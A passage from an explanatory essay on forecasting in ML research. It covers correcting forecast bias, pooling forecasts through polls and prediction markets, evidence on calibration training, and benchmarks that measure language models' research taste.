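where *n* is the number of forecasts and *k* is the variance of individual errors divided by the variance of the biases that seem plausible beforehand. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 6 points and plausible biases one of 3, *k* is 36 ÷ 9, or 4. After 16 data-mix forecasts with an average error of 5 points, the correction is 4 points. After only three forecasts with the same average error, it would be about 2.

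Subtracting 4 points from every forecast would turn a predicted drop of 3 points into a predicted rise. If the errors grow with the size of the predicted drop, shrinking forecasts by a fixed proportion is better. For example, if the 16 predicted drops averaged 15 points, reducing that average to 11 means multiplying each forecast by 0.73, so a prediction of 3 points becomes 2.2 and a prediction of 20 becomes about 15.

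Researchers can also change a credence too much. On 4 March 2023 Turner lowered his credence that vectors like the cheese vector would work on language models from 60% to 35%, because a few other vectors had failed in the maze network. On 9 March he raised it to 65% after more results. The first change cut the odds from 1.5 to 0.54. That cut was justified only if the failures were about 2.8 times as likely if the technique wouldn't work on language models as if it would. A researcher who works out this ratio before changing a credence may notice that the evidence is too weak for the change.

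Scoring both the original and the corrected forecasts on the next batch shows whether the correction is still needed. Someone who knows they overestimate the effect of data mixes may already be predicting smaller drops, and multiplying those forecasts by 0.73 would correct the same bias twice.

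## Pooling forecasts and running a prediction market inside a laboratory

A researcher who corrects their own biases still has only one person's information. A colleague may know that the automatic judge misgrades polite answers, or that a similar data mix failed last year. A laboratory can use that knowledge by pooling its members' forecasts in a poll or a prediction market.

### An anonymous poll before each results meeting

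A poll is the simplest method. A day before the meeting, the organizer sends out the question, the resolution rule and a few known results. Each person enters a median, an 80% interval and, for any threshold that affects a decision, a probability that the result will cross it. Nobody sees the other answers until the poll closes. At the meeting, the organizer shows the forecasts and their average before revealing the result.

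Suppose the five colleagues who forecast data mix D gave 20%, 22%, 24%, 28% and 31%, and the rate turns out to be 29%. Their squared errors are 81, 49, 25, 1 and 4, which average 32. Their average forecast, 25%, has a squared error of only 16. The difference, also 16, is the variance of the five forecasts. This is true of any set of forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

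The average forecast's error is therefore never larger than the forecasters' average error, and the difference grows as they disagree more. Individuals can still be more accurate than the average, as the colleagues who said 28% and 31% were here. The same formula applies to credences and Brier scores.

Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that everyone shares. If each person's error has standard deviation *σ*, and any two people's errors have correlation *r*, the error of the average of *n* forecasts has standard deviation *σ*√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). The table uses a *σ* of 6 points.

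| Forecasters | Error of the average if errors are independent | Error of the average if errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 5 | 2.7 points | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 1.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.2 points |

Members of a team have usually read the same papers and heard the same talks, so their errors are probably correlated. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other made similar trades in the company's prediction markets. Five forecasts from different teams may therefore be more useful than twenty from the same office.

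An average of probabilities can also be too cautious. Suppose three colleagues each start at 50%, and separate evidence raises each of them to 70%. Someone who had all three pieces of evidence should be about 93% sure, but the average is 70%. If all three had seen the same evidence, 70% would be right. The organizer can ask forecasters for their reasons to find out which case applies.

### How an automated market maker works

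In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on an event. The usual contract, according to *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* (2009), pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price can serve as a forecast of the event's probability. A contract that costs 62 cents implies a probability of about 62%.

In a small laboratory's prediction market, someone who wants to buy may find nobody willing to sell. The economist Robin Hanson, who in the 1990s proposed betting on scientific questions, designed a program that always offers to trade. Hanson's (2007) *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* describes it as combining a scoring rule, which works for one person, with a betting market, which works for a group.

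The program sets the price from *s*, the number of "yes" shares it has sold minus the number it has bought back, and *b*, a fixed number called the liquidity:

price = *e*^(*s*/*b*) ÷ (*e*^(*s*/*b*) + 1).

When *s* is zero, the price is 50%. Each purchase raises it slightly, so a buyer pays a little more for each successive share. The total cost of moving from *s*₁ to *s*₂ is

*b* ln(1 + *e*^(*s*₂/*b*)) − *b* ln(1 + *e*^(*s*₁/*b*)).

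Suppose each winning share pays 1 point and the liquidity is 100. A colleague who buys 50 "yes" shares at the start pays 100 × (ln(1 + *e*^0.5) − ln 2), or about 28.1 points, and moves the price to about 62%. If the statement comes true, the shares pay 50 points and the colleague gains 21.9. If it is false, the colleague loses the 28.1 points.

These payments are a form of the logarithmic score. A trader who moves the price gains *b* times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the outcome that occurred. In this example, the gain is 100 × ln(0.62 ÷ 0.50), or 21.9 using the unrounded price. The trader is paid for improving on the previous forecast, and because the log score is proper, a trader who cares only about expected points does best by moving the price to their own credence.

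A second colleague, who believes the probability is 40%, buys "no" shares until the price falls to 40%. If the statement is false, this colleague gains 46.3 points and the first loses 28.1, so the market operator loses 18.2. If it is true, the second colleague loses 44.2 points and the first gains 21.9, so the operator gains 22.3. The operator's net loss depends only on how much the final price improves on the starting price as a forecast, however many people trade.

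The operator loses the most if traders push the price all the way to the right answer. Starting from 50%, that loss is *b* ln 2, where *b* is the liquidity, or 69.3 points when *b* is 100. Liquidity also determines how far one person can move the price.

| Liquidity | Cost of the first 50 "yes" shares | Price afterwards | Most the operator can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37.7 points | 92% | 13.9 points |
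| 100 | 28.1 points | 62% | 69.3 points |
| 500 | 25.6 points | 52% | 346.6 points |

When liquidity is low, one modest trade almost entirely determines the price, but when it is high, a few colleagues with limited points can hardly move the price. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a forum post on the rule, suggests setting liquidity according to the importance of the question, because liquidity determines how much traders earn for finding things out.

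The market doesn't have to open at 50%. The nine earlier mixes gave a baseline of 56% for the statement that mix A would bring the rate below 30%, and that would have been a better starting price. The operator's largest possible loss would then have been 82.1 points, because traders could earn more by correctly predicting "no".

### Markets inside companies

The most detailed evidence from workplaces comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a study of markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a producer of fuels, chemicals and other materials. Google's markets were mostly about whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. Ford's covered weekly car sales and the appeal of possible new features, and Koch's covered outside events such as commodity prices.

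| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Average trades per market | 262 | 62 | 9 |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
| Squared error compared with experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% to 9% lower |

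Ford's result is the most impressive, because the company employed specialists to forecast sales and relied on their numbers to plan production. But it rests on 78 forecasts for six vehicle lines, and an improvement that large could be due to chance. The experts at Google and Koch only helped set up the questions, for instance by dividing the possible numbers of Gmail users into five equally likely ranges. They may have put less effort into this than Ford's specialists put into their forecasts.

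Google's traders were too optimistic, mainly about whether projects would finish on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that the markets overpriced on-time completion by about 24 percentage points. People working on a project, and their friends, were more likely than other traders to bet on good outcomes, and new employees were also optimistic. These biases had largely disappeared by the end of the period, partly because experienced traders bet against them and partly because unsuccessful traders stopped trading.

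The second cause matters to a laboratory that wants practice as well as forecasts, because when poor forecasters leave, the price improves but the people who most need feedback stop getting it. The manager who started Koch's markets hoped they would teach colleagues to think in probabilities and face their mistakes. Koch's prices were well calibrated from the beginning, so we can't tell from them whether anyone learned to do this from the markets.

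Companies didn't always keep their prediction markets, even when the prices were accurate. *Corporate prediction markets aggregate* (Information Transfer Economics, 2015) relays a comment by Hanson that the firms in the study had discontinued theirs. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Asterisk) calls the record of corporate markets mixed.

### Markets on the results of studies

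Scientists have also traded on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran markets on 44 psychology studies. They gave each trader $100 to bet with, and an average of 27 people traded on each study. Before trading, the same people estimated in a survey how likely each finding was to hold up.

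In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) combined this project with three later ones in psychology, economics and social science, for a total of 103 findings. The traders in each project answered a survey before trading, so the market and survey forecasts can be compared for the same people.

Predicting a new experiment is closer to what a laboratory needs. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes...*, ran markets on 22 hypotheses about when groups playing an online game would innovate. The experiments were part of a social science programme at DARPA, a US military agency that funds research. A hypothesis counted as supported if the data were at least ten times as likely under it as under a stated alternative.

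In the next table, a forecast counts as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. The last column and the DARPA figures are calculated from the published results.

| Markets | Questions | Market right | Poll right | Always predicting the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology replications, Dreber and colleagues | 41 completed | 71% | 58% | 61% |
| Four replication projects, Gordon and colleagues | 103 | 73% | 66% | 50% |
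| New DARPA experiments, Viganola and colleagues | 22 | 50% | About 50% | 73% |

The market in the replication projects was clearly informative, since only 3 of the 31 findings that its prices predicted would fail went on to replicate. But someone could have matched its accuracy of about 73% by predicting that only findings with strong statistical evidence in the original paper (a p-value of 0.005 or less) would replicate. Those findings replicated 74% of the time, and the rest 28%.

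Viganola and colleagues suggest that forecasting was harder in their study because a new experiment has no original p-value to consult. Only 6 of the 22 hypotheses were supported, while the average final price was 58%, so the prices would have misled anyone who took them at face value. The market's Brier score was about 0.27 and the poll's about 0.26, both worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The study had 39 traders and 22 related hypotheses, which is too little data to rule out some forecasting skill. The average price over the second half of the trading period also predicted the results better than the final price did.

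The traders also bet on the size of each effect, using a contract that covered effects from −1 to 1 standard deviation. Three of the 22 results fell outside that range. A laboratory that runs a market on a numerical result should choose a range wide enough to include results that seem very unlikely.

### Markets compared with polls

Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) quotes a news report that the psychology markets did far better than any individual trader. That comparison overstates the benefit of a market, because an average of everyone's survey answers would also beat most individuals. It is more useful to compare the market's accuracy with that average.

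The market seems to add a little to the poll. Across the 103 findings, the difference in accuracy between the market (73%) and the poll (66%) could be due to chance. The market's forecasts were significantly closer to the outcomes, with an average distance of 0.384 compared with 0.423 for the poll. But this measure is improper and rewards extreme forecasts, and market prices were more extreme than poll averages. Brier scores, which are proper, come to about 0.19 for the market and 0.20 for the poll when calculated from the published averages and correlations, so the market still does slightly better.

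Some of that lead may come from timing, because people answered the survey first and then traded for up to two weeks. By the time they traded, they had had more time to read the papers and could see what others thought. A second poll after a discussion would have given them some of the same advantages. The repliCATS project collected thousands of replication estimates through a structured procedure with repeated rounds. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* lists it among projects whose predictions were right 61% to 86% of the time.

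Markets and polls also tend to make the same mistakes. In the pooled replication data, the average forecast was 63% in the markets and 61% in the surveys, but only about half of the findings replicated. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields* (2020), another DARPA-funded project, found a correlation of 0.935 between its market and survey forecasts. A laboratory whose polls are too optimistic can't expect a market among the same people to correct them.

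Weighting forecasts by people's self-rated expertise didn't help either. When Dreber and colleagues tried it with survey answers, accuracy fell from 58% to 50%.

Another advantage of polls as practice is that everyone who answers gives a credence that the team can score. In a market, a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to trade, so leaves no record. Someone who does trade may stop before moving the price to their own credence because they are short of points.

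### What is known about markets in AI laboratories

No AI laboratory appears to have published the results of an internal prediction market on its own experiments. Google now develops leading AI models, but its markets in the study above ran from 2005 to 2007 and covered products and business goals.

In alignment research, people set up public prediction markets about Turner's work on activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations. In 2023 Turner mentioned that these markets still used the technique's earlier name, "algebraic value editing". There appears to be no published analysis of how many people traded or how accurate the prices were, so we know that some people wanted such forecasts but not whether the forecasts were good. The maze-network questionnaire was a poll rather than a market, and few people answered it.

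Laboratories may well run polls or markets that they don't publish. Without those records, the case for a market on machine-learning experiments depends on evidence from companies and social science, where most questions took weeks or months to settle.

### Design failures and how to prevent them

When a market has few traders, its price can be one person's opinion. More than 50 people signed up for the DARPA markets, but only 39 completed the survey and traded. With that study's liquidity and budgets, one person could have moved a price from 50% to 90% by spending about four fifths of their points for that set of markets. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, points out that his rule still works as an ordinary scoring rule when there are few traders, so that person would at least have had a reason to be honest.

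Koch's markets were well calibrated even though they averaged only nine trades each, perhaps because the company set its starting prices carefully. Ford opened its markets on car features at 50%, and early prices stayed too close to that figure. A small laboratory can poll everyone first, open the market at the average of their answers, and limit how many shares each person can hold.

The people running an experiment know the most about its code and data, but they may also be attached to the idea. Dreber and colleagues barred 14 participants from trading on replications they were helping to carry out. At Google, project members traded more optimistically than others, and their trades were neither reliably profitable nor unprofitable. A laboratory can bar experimenters from the market but record their forecasts separately before launch, then compare those forecasts with the market's over several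 months. It should close the market at launch, before anyone can see the training curves.

A prediction market can give researchers a reason to delay or spoil a result. Someone who has bet against a mix could put off fixing a bug in it or stop its training early. A colleague who notices a bug might keep quiet until they have traded. If a crashed run voids the market and everyone gets their points back, a trader who expects to lose benefits from a crash.

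A lab can best prevent cheating by keeping rewards too small to tempt anyone and by excluding anyone who can change the result. Someone with no shares should decide whether a run is void. If a run fails, the team should repeat it if possible rather than cancel the bets. Rewards should rise steadily with points, as they did in Google's raffle, rather than go only to the winner.

If the head of the laboratory predicts that a mix will work, others may copy the forecast. Their forecasts then add almost no information, and their agreement makes the average look more reliable than it is. Closed polls prevent this if senior people also keep their views to themselves until everyone has answered. In a market, the team can hide traders' names, but the price still influences people.

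Anonymity can also help bad news reach managers. Google failed for six consecutive quarters to hire an executive for a new project, and traders in its prediction market had bet heavily against success. A senior executive acknowledged this at a company meeting and joked about the "lack of brown-nosing". The company changed its plans and made the hire the next quarter. This is one anecdote, but it shows how a low forecast can lead to action.

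Cowgill and Zitzewitz, however, know of four companies where senior management shut down or restricted a market after it predicted problems with a project. Before forecasting begins, a laboratory should agree on who will see the forecasts and what will happen if they are discouraging.

A market's price can reveal confidential information. If a market on whether a new training method works rises to 95%, everyone who can see the price learns that the method is promising, even if they never trade. Google decided not to run markets on the goals most relevant to its share price, such as advertising revenue. A laboratory can restrict each question to people who already have access to the experiment and refer to treatments by neutral labels. If that leaves only five or six people, the laboratory should use a poll instead of a market.

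When a laboratory uses market prices to decide which experiments to run, trades on an experiment that never takes place normally have to be cancelled. A sceptic who correctly pushes down the price of a bad idea may therefore earn nothing, because the team drops it. Dreber and colleagues mention the option of opening markets on many studies and then choosing some at random to replicate. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* describes a project that used a market to choose which experiments to replicate. If a laboratory tries this, running a few randomly chosen experiments with low market prices would give traders a reason to price every idea honestly, and would show whether good ideas were being rejected.

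### When a poll is enough

A poll is nearly always enough for an experiment that runs overnight. It takes a few minutes, works with five people and records a forecast from each person that can be scored later. A market needs software, rules that everyone understands and enough traders that the price doesn't depend on one or two people.

A market is easier to justify when a question stays open for weeks, relevant news keeps arriving, and many people each know part of the answer. One example is whether a large training project will meet its target by a certain date, although Google's markets were most optimistic about this kind of question. In the replication markets, about 65% of the total reduction in error came in the first hour, so leaving a market open longer may add little unless new information appears.

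A laboratory can try a market on a few long-running questions and poll the same people again on the day the market closes. This would be a fairer test of markets against polls than the published comparisons, because both forecasts would draw on the same information.

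## Whether skill at predicting small experiments carries over to choosing research directions

Polls and markets forecast the results of experiments that somebody has already proposed. Researchers also have to decide what to work on for the next year, and some practise predicting results in the hope of getting better at that too. Nanda believes that improving one part of research taste often helps the others. Whether practice at predicting has this effect depends on which skills it builds.

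Suppose the sycophancy team can spend a year either searching for better training data or developing a way to detect sycophancy from a model's internal activity. To choose well, the team needs well-calibrated probabilities and enough knowledge of how models behave to tell which project is more likely to work. It also has to judge which questions matter, because making a model agree with fewer of 500 false claims may do little for the people who use it. Predicting the rate for mix A gives practice in calibration and in understanding how models behave, but not in judging which questions matter, because the team had already chosen the question.

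### Reasons to expect carry-over and reasons to doubt it

Choosing a research direction involves many of the same predictions as running small experiments. The data project can succeed only if some mix makes the model agree with fewer false claims without also making it reject true ones. Someone who has predicted the results of thirty mixes probably has a better idea of how likely that is than someone who has predicted none.

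Overconfidence that hardly matters for one overnight experiment can also change a decision about a year-long project, because it compounds across steps. If a project needs five independent steps to work and a researcher gives each a 90% chance, the project has a 59% chance of working. If the researcher's record shows that their 90% predictions come true only 70% of the time, that chance falls to 17%.

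Researchers get far less practice at choosing directions than at predicting small experiments. Someone who starts two projects a year would need about ten years to collect the 20 predictions that can reveal gross overconfidence, and the field will have changed by then. They also never see how the projects they turned down would have gone.

The result of a project also depends on who pursues it, whereas Mix A would give roughly the same rate whoever launched the training run. In a year-long project, one researcher may keep going after eight bad months and succeed, while another may lose interest after two and fail, so one failure is weak evidence that the direction was bad.

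The value of a direction matters as much as its chance of success. Suppose the data project has an 80% chance of producing something worth 1 unit, and the detection project has a 20% chance of producing something worth 10. Their expected values are 0.8 and 2, so detection is the better choice. A researcher who knows both probabilities exactly but thinks successful detection is worth only 3 units would calculate its expected value as 0.6 and choose the data project. More practice at predicting rates of agreement would not correct that mistake.

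### Calibration training and new kinds of question

Psychologists have tested carry-over most directly for calibration, which is how closely people's stated probabilities match how often they are right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each. After each session, participants spent a few minutes discussing their own calibration charts and scores. Their calibration improved greatly, with almost all of the improvement coming after the first round of feedback. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern.

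A researcher who scores twenty predictions a month would take ten months to reach 200. After that, making more predictions of the same kind may not improve the researcher's calibration much, but it could still teach them more about models.

Calibration and knowledge of a subject seem to need separate training. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) tested this with probability judgments about art history. People who received feedback on their accuracy became less overconfident, but their discrimination did not improve. People who were taught about art history improved at discrimination but became more overconfident. A researcher who reads a lot about training data may likewise get better at ranking data mixes but become too sure of the ranking, so a review should cover both the prediction's score and what the result showed about the model.

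Two later studies tested whether training with general-knowledge questions helps people with other questions. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, studied 54 current and recent students at a school of petroleum engineering. The students gave 80% intervals for quantities such as the number of countries the Nile crosses. One group then received charts of their results and advice on giving wider intervals. Both groups then answered more general-knowledge questions, followed by technical ones about petroleum engineering.

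Before the feedback, the trained group's intervals contained the right answer 42% of the time. Afterwards, they did so 59% of the time for general questions but only 50% for technical ones. By this measure, the students seem to have carried about half of the improvement over to their own field. But they did no better on the technical questions than the untrained group, which may have had an advantage because 72% of its members had already learned about calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group. Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that any transfer was far from complete, and suggest that students didn't recognize that the same lesson applied.

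Practising on several kinds of question may help the skill carry over to choosing research directions. Babadimas and colleagues report that Adams and Adams found moderate carry-over in an early study that trained people on several tasks. A researcher could mix predictions about training runs with predictions about deadlines, reviewers' decisions and other teams' results. They could also reread their calibration record before judging a new direction.

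The other study, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, was more encouraging. Over 11 weeks, 153 business students made 52 forecasts of American college football games. Less than half an hour of generic training modestly reduced their overconfidence and improved their Brier scores. The study was exploratory and compared matched groups of students, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gain.

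Training can also teach people to be less confident in general, which looks like better calibration only if they were overconfident to begin with. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course. The analysts gave 90% intervals for city populations and answered true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger.

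Before the course, the analysts' intervals were too narrow, but they were underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Afterwards, their intervals were much better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident on the questions. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. There was no untrained comparison group, but the pattern suggests that the course mostly lowered confidence, whether or not it was too high.

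Stone and Opel write that people are commonly overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones. If routine experiments are easy to predict and research directions are hard, a researcher may need to become more confident about the first and less confident about the second. Applying a correction learned from overnight runs to a year-long project would then make the forecast worse.

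### Forecasts of more distant events

The largest test of forecasting training comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a US government forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. Most questions were about world events between a month and a year away. The project randomly gave some volunteers about an hour of training in probability, common biases and the use of comparison classes, which means starting from how often similar events have happened (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*).

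The trained volunteers were more accurate than the untrained ones in all four years. They also updated their forecasts on each question more often, which may explain part of the benefit, although the training seems to have had a direct effect as well. Because the project assigned the training at random, this is better evidence than a comparison of people who chose to practise with people who didn't. But the training taught general forecasting methods, which the volunteers used on the questions they had signed up to answer, and nobody tested whether they became better at deciding which questions to ask.

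When trained volunteers recorded which of the principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes was significantly associated with better forecasts. A laboratory could use comparison classes to judge a research direction by counting how many of its last ten similar projects produced a usable result.

Forecasters' accuracy in the project was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.65 between one year and the next, and DellaVigna and Vivalt likewise found that people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well. The best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead, so skill can make up for a somewhat longer time horizon. Kokotajlo adds that world events seem somewhat predictable up to about two years ahead but much less so at five years or more, and the importance of a research direction may take that long to become clear.

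Social scientists did less well when they forecast trends in their own subjects. The Forecasting Collaborative asked 86 teams for monthly forecasts of measures such as life satisfaction and political polarization, up to a year ahead (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023). On average, the teams were no more accurate than three simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of the general public. They clearly beat all three models on only one of the twelve measures.

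Six months later, with more data and a shorter period to predict, teams beat all three models on five of the twelve. The shorter period, the extra data and the arrival of new teams may all have helped. Only one of the top teams from the first round was among the winners of the second. This doesn't contradict the stable accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, because winning a single contest depends heavily on luck. But it suggests that a laboratory shouldn't trust someone's choice of research direction just because their last major choice succeeded.

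The first round also began in May 2020, early in the covid-19 pandemic, when past trends were unusually unreliable for forecasting. They may be similarly unreliable for machine-learning researchers choosing directions while the field is progressing quickly.

Even an honest forecaster can look badly calibrated when results arrive slowly. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast should always expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect this only if they regard the events as independent.

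Research directions often depend on the same assumption, such as that findings from small models also hold for large ones. Suppose a researcher gives that assumption a 50% chance of being true. Each of ten projects has an 80% chance of success if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so the researcher should estimate a 50% chance for each project. But about eight of the ten will succeed if the assumption is true, making the researcher look too pessimistic, and about two will succeed if it is false, making the researcher look too optimistic. Either way, the results will provide little evidence about whether the estimates were reasonable.

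### Trial leaders' forecasts of their own trials

Choosing to run a clinical trial is much like choosing a research direction, because it commits the trial's leader to years of work on one treatment. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues collected forecasts from 740 trial leaders soon after they registered a trial, for *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022). Each leader gave the probability that their trial would show a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome, recruit its planned number of patients, and finish on time.

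The last two columns of the next table come from applying Murphy's formula to the published figures. One shows the score after removing miscalibration, and the other the score for giving every trial the same probability, equal to the actual frequency.

| Event | Trials with a known result | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | Score without miscalibration | Score for a constant forecast |
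|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The leaders were too optimistic about all three events, and their forecasts were no better than answering 50% every time. But they did know something about whether their treatments would work. If you pick one trial that succeeded and one that didn't, the leader of the successful trial had given the higher probability about 76% of the time. Recalibrating the forecasts would have made them useful.

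Recalibration would have helped much less with deadlines, because the leaders had almost no idea which trials would finish on time. It would have removed most of the error, but the corrected forecasts would have been barely better than giving every trial the same low probability. Historical records were a better guide. About 27% of comparable trials had finished on time, and forecasting 27% for every trial would have scored 0.14.

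A laboratory can therefore ask the person proposing a project how likely it is to work, correct the answer for optimism, and estimate the finishing date from past projects. The study is a limited guide because only 16.7% of the invited leaders took part, and few of their trials had reported a main result by the time of the analysis. Each leader also forecast only one trial, and nobody measured how well they predicted smaller experiments. The study shows experienced researchers can misjudge their own projects, but it doesn't test whether practice would have helped.

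### Designing experiments for a given problem

Designing a series of experiments lies somewhere between predicting one result and choosing a direction. Jaffe and Sherburn measure it in TasteVal with a *compute multiplier*, which compares how much computing time two researchers need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = time the human expert needs ÷ time the other researcher needs.

If the expert reaches a score after 40 hours on one graphics processor and a language model reaches it after 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn take the weaker attempt's final score and find when the stronger attempt first reached it. For each task, the expert is the best of at least two people who tried it. Opus 5.5, the strongest model they tested, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

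Jaffe and Sherburn call prediction "instrumental" to this kind of taste, meaning that it is useful for designing experiments well. Suppose a researcher has twenty ideas that each take two hours to test. If they correctly rule out ten beforehand, they need 20 hours instead of 40. If they wrongly rule out the best idea, they may never reach the score they would have reached by testing everything. The benefit therefore depends on knowing which predictions are reliable enough to justify skipping the experiment.

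In the closest test of this argument, Opus 5.0 had to keep generating text while each experiment ran, until it had generated 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the experiment had finished. It often wrote numeric predictions. The altered agent's 1.38-fold gain in efficiency could be due to chance.

Even if the gain is real, it could come from the agent's conditions for stopping experiments early, since cancelling a hopeless run saves computing time. The agent cancelled about 3.4 experiments per attempt, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary agent, although those averages cover partly different tasks. Such conditions do depend on predictions, because "stop if accuracy is below 60% after an hour" assumes that a good run would be above 60% by then. But the experiment can't separate the effect of writing predictions from the effect of thinking for longer.

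The trends in TasteVal are also inconclusive. The compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. Jaffe and Sherburn report no similar acceleration in their prediction test, where average error fell steadily. This difference is only weak evidence that something other than prediction drove the recent gains, because a small improvement in prediction might save a lot of computing time.

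TasteVal also gives every participant a problem and a clear score, which people choosing a direction seldom have. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in a variant of four tasks, so models had to work out how to measure progress. The multiplier fell by about half for Opus 5.0 and slightly more for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance, but they suggest that some skill at designing experiments depends on having a good measure of success. The benchmark doesn't test the ability to judge which problems are worth solving.

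### Why directions are hard to score

The evidence on whether people give honest probabilities comes mainly from studies of students, intelligence analysts and volunteers. Studies of trial leaders show how well people know their own projects, and most of the evidence on prediction and experimental design in machine learning comes from studies of language models. To test how well anyone judges which questions matter, researchers need a way to score the choice of question, and existing tests use substitutes for the outcome.

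In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of whether language models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. (It is separate from TasteVal.) They point out that safety research often concerns the risks of future AI systems, or whether a model intends to deceive, so a project's success is hard to check. They therefore scored each answer against the preferences of experienced safety researchers.

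Getting researchers to agree took considerable work. A language model wrote the proposals. Groups of four researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues estimated agreement by comparing the preferences of researchers in different pairs.

| Preferences compared | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
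| After discussion, strong confidence only | 68% |
| Final test: strong confidence and ratings at least two points apart | 77% |

Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers felt strongly and saw a large difference, but another researcher would still disagree about one time in four. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, while others were about how well a technique would work. The best language model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time.

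These figures measure agreement, and researchers can agree on the wrong answer. When Wen and colleagues asked experts which of two machine-learning ideas had worked better, the majority was right for only 22 of 45 pairs. A model or trainee that scored 77% on TASTE would have learned to share experienced researchers' preferences, which is useful only to the extent that those preferences are good.

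The low initial agreement also complicates Nanda's suggestion that junior researchers predict a mentor's answers. A junior researcher who disagrees with one mentor about a direction may not be wrong, since another mentor might have agreed with them. Asking two mentors to discuss the choice first would give the junior researcher a steadier standard to learn from.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead uses what a field did next as the substitute. It gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The models could cover a similar range of tasks and methods, but they rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on to pursue.

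Researchers in a field may follow fashion or funding, so a good idea that they all overlooked would count against the model that proposed it. *IdeaTaste* offers some evidence that this was not the main problem. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest marks to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. But the experts were judging how likely the proposals were to succeed, so this check also depends on opinions about research directions rather than on results.
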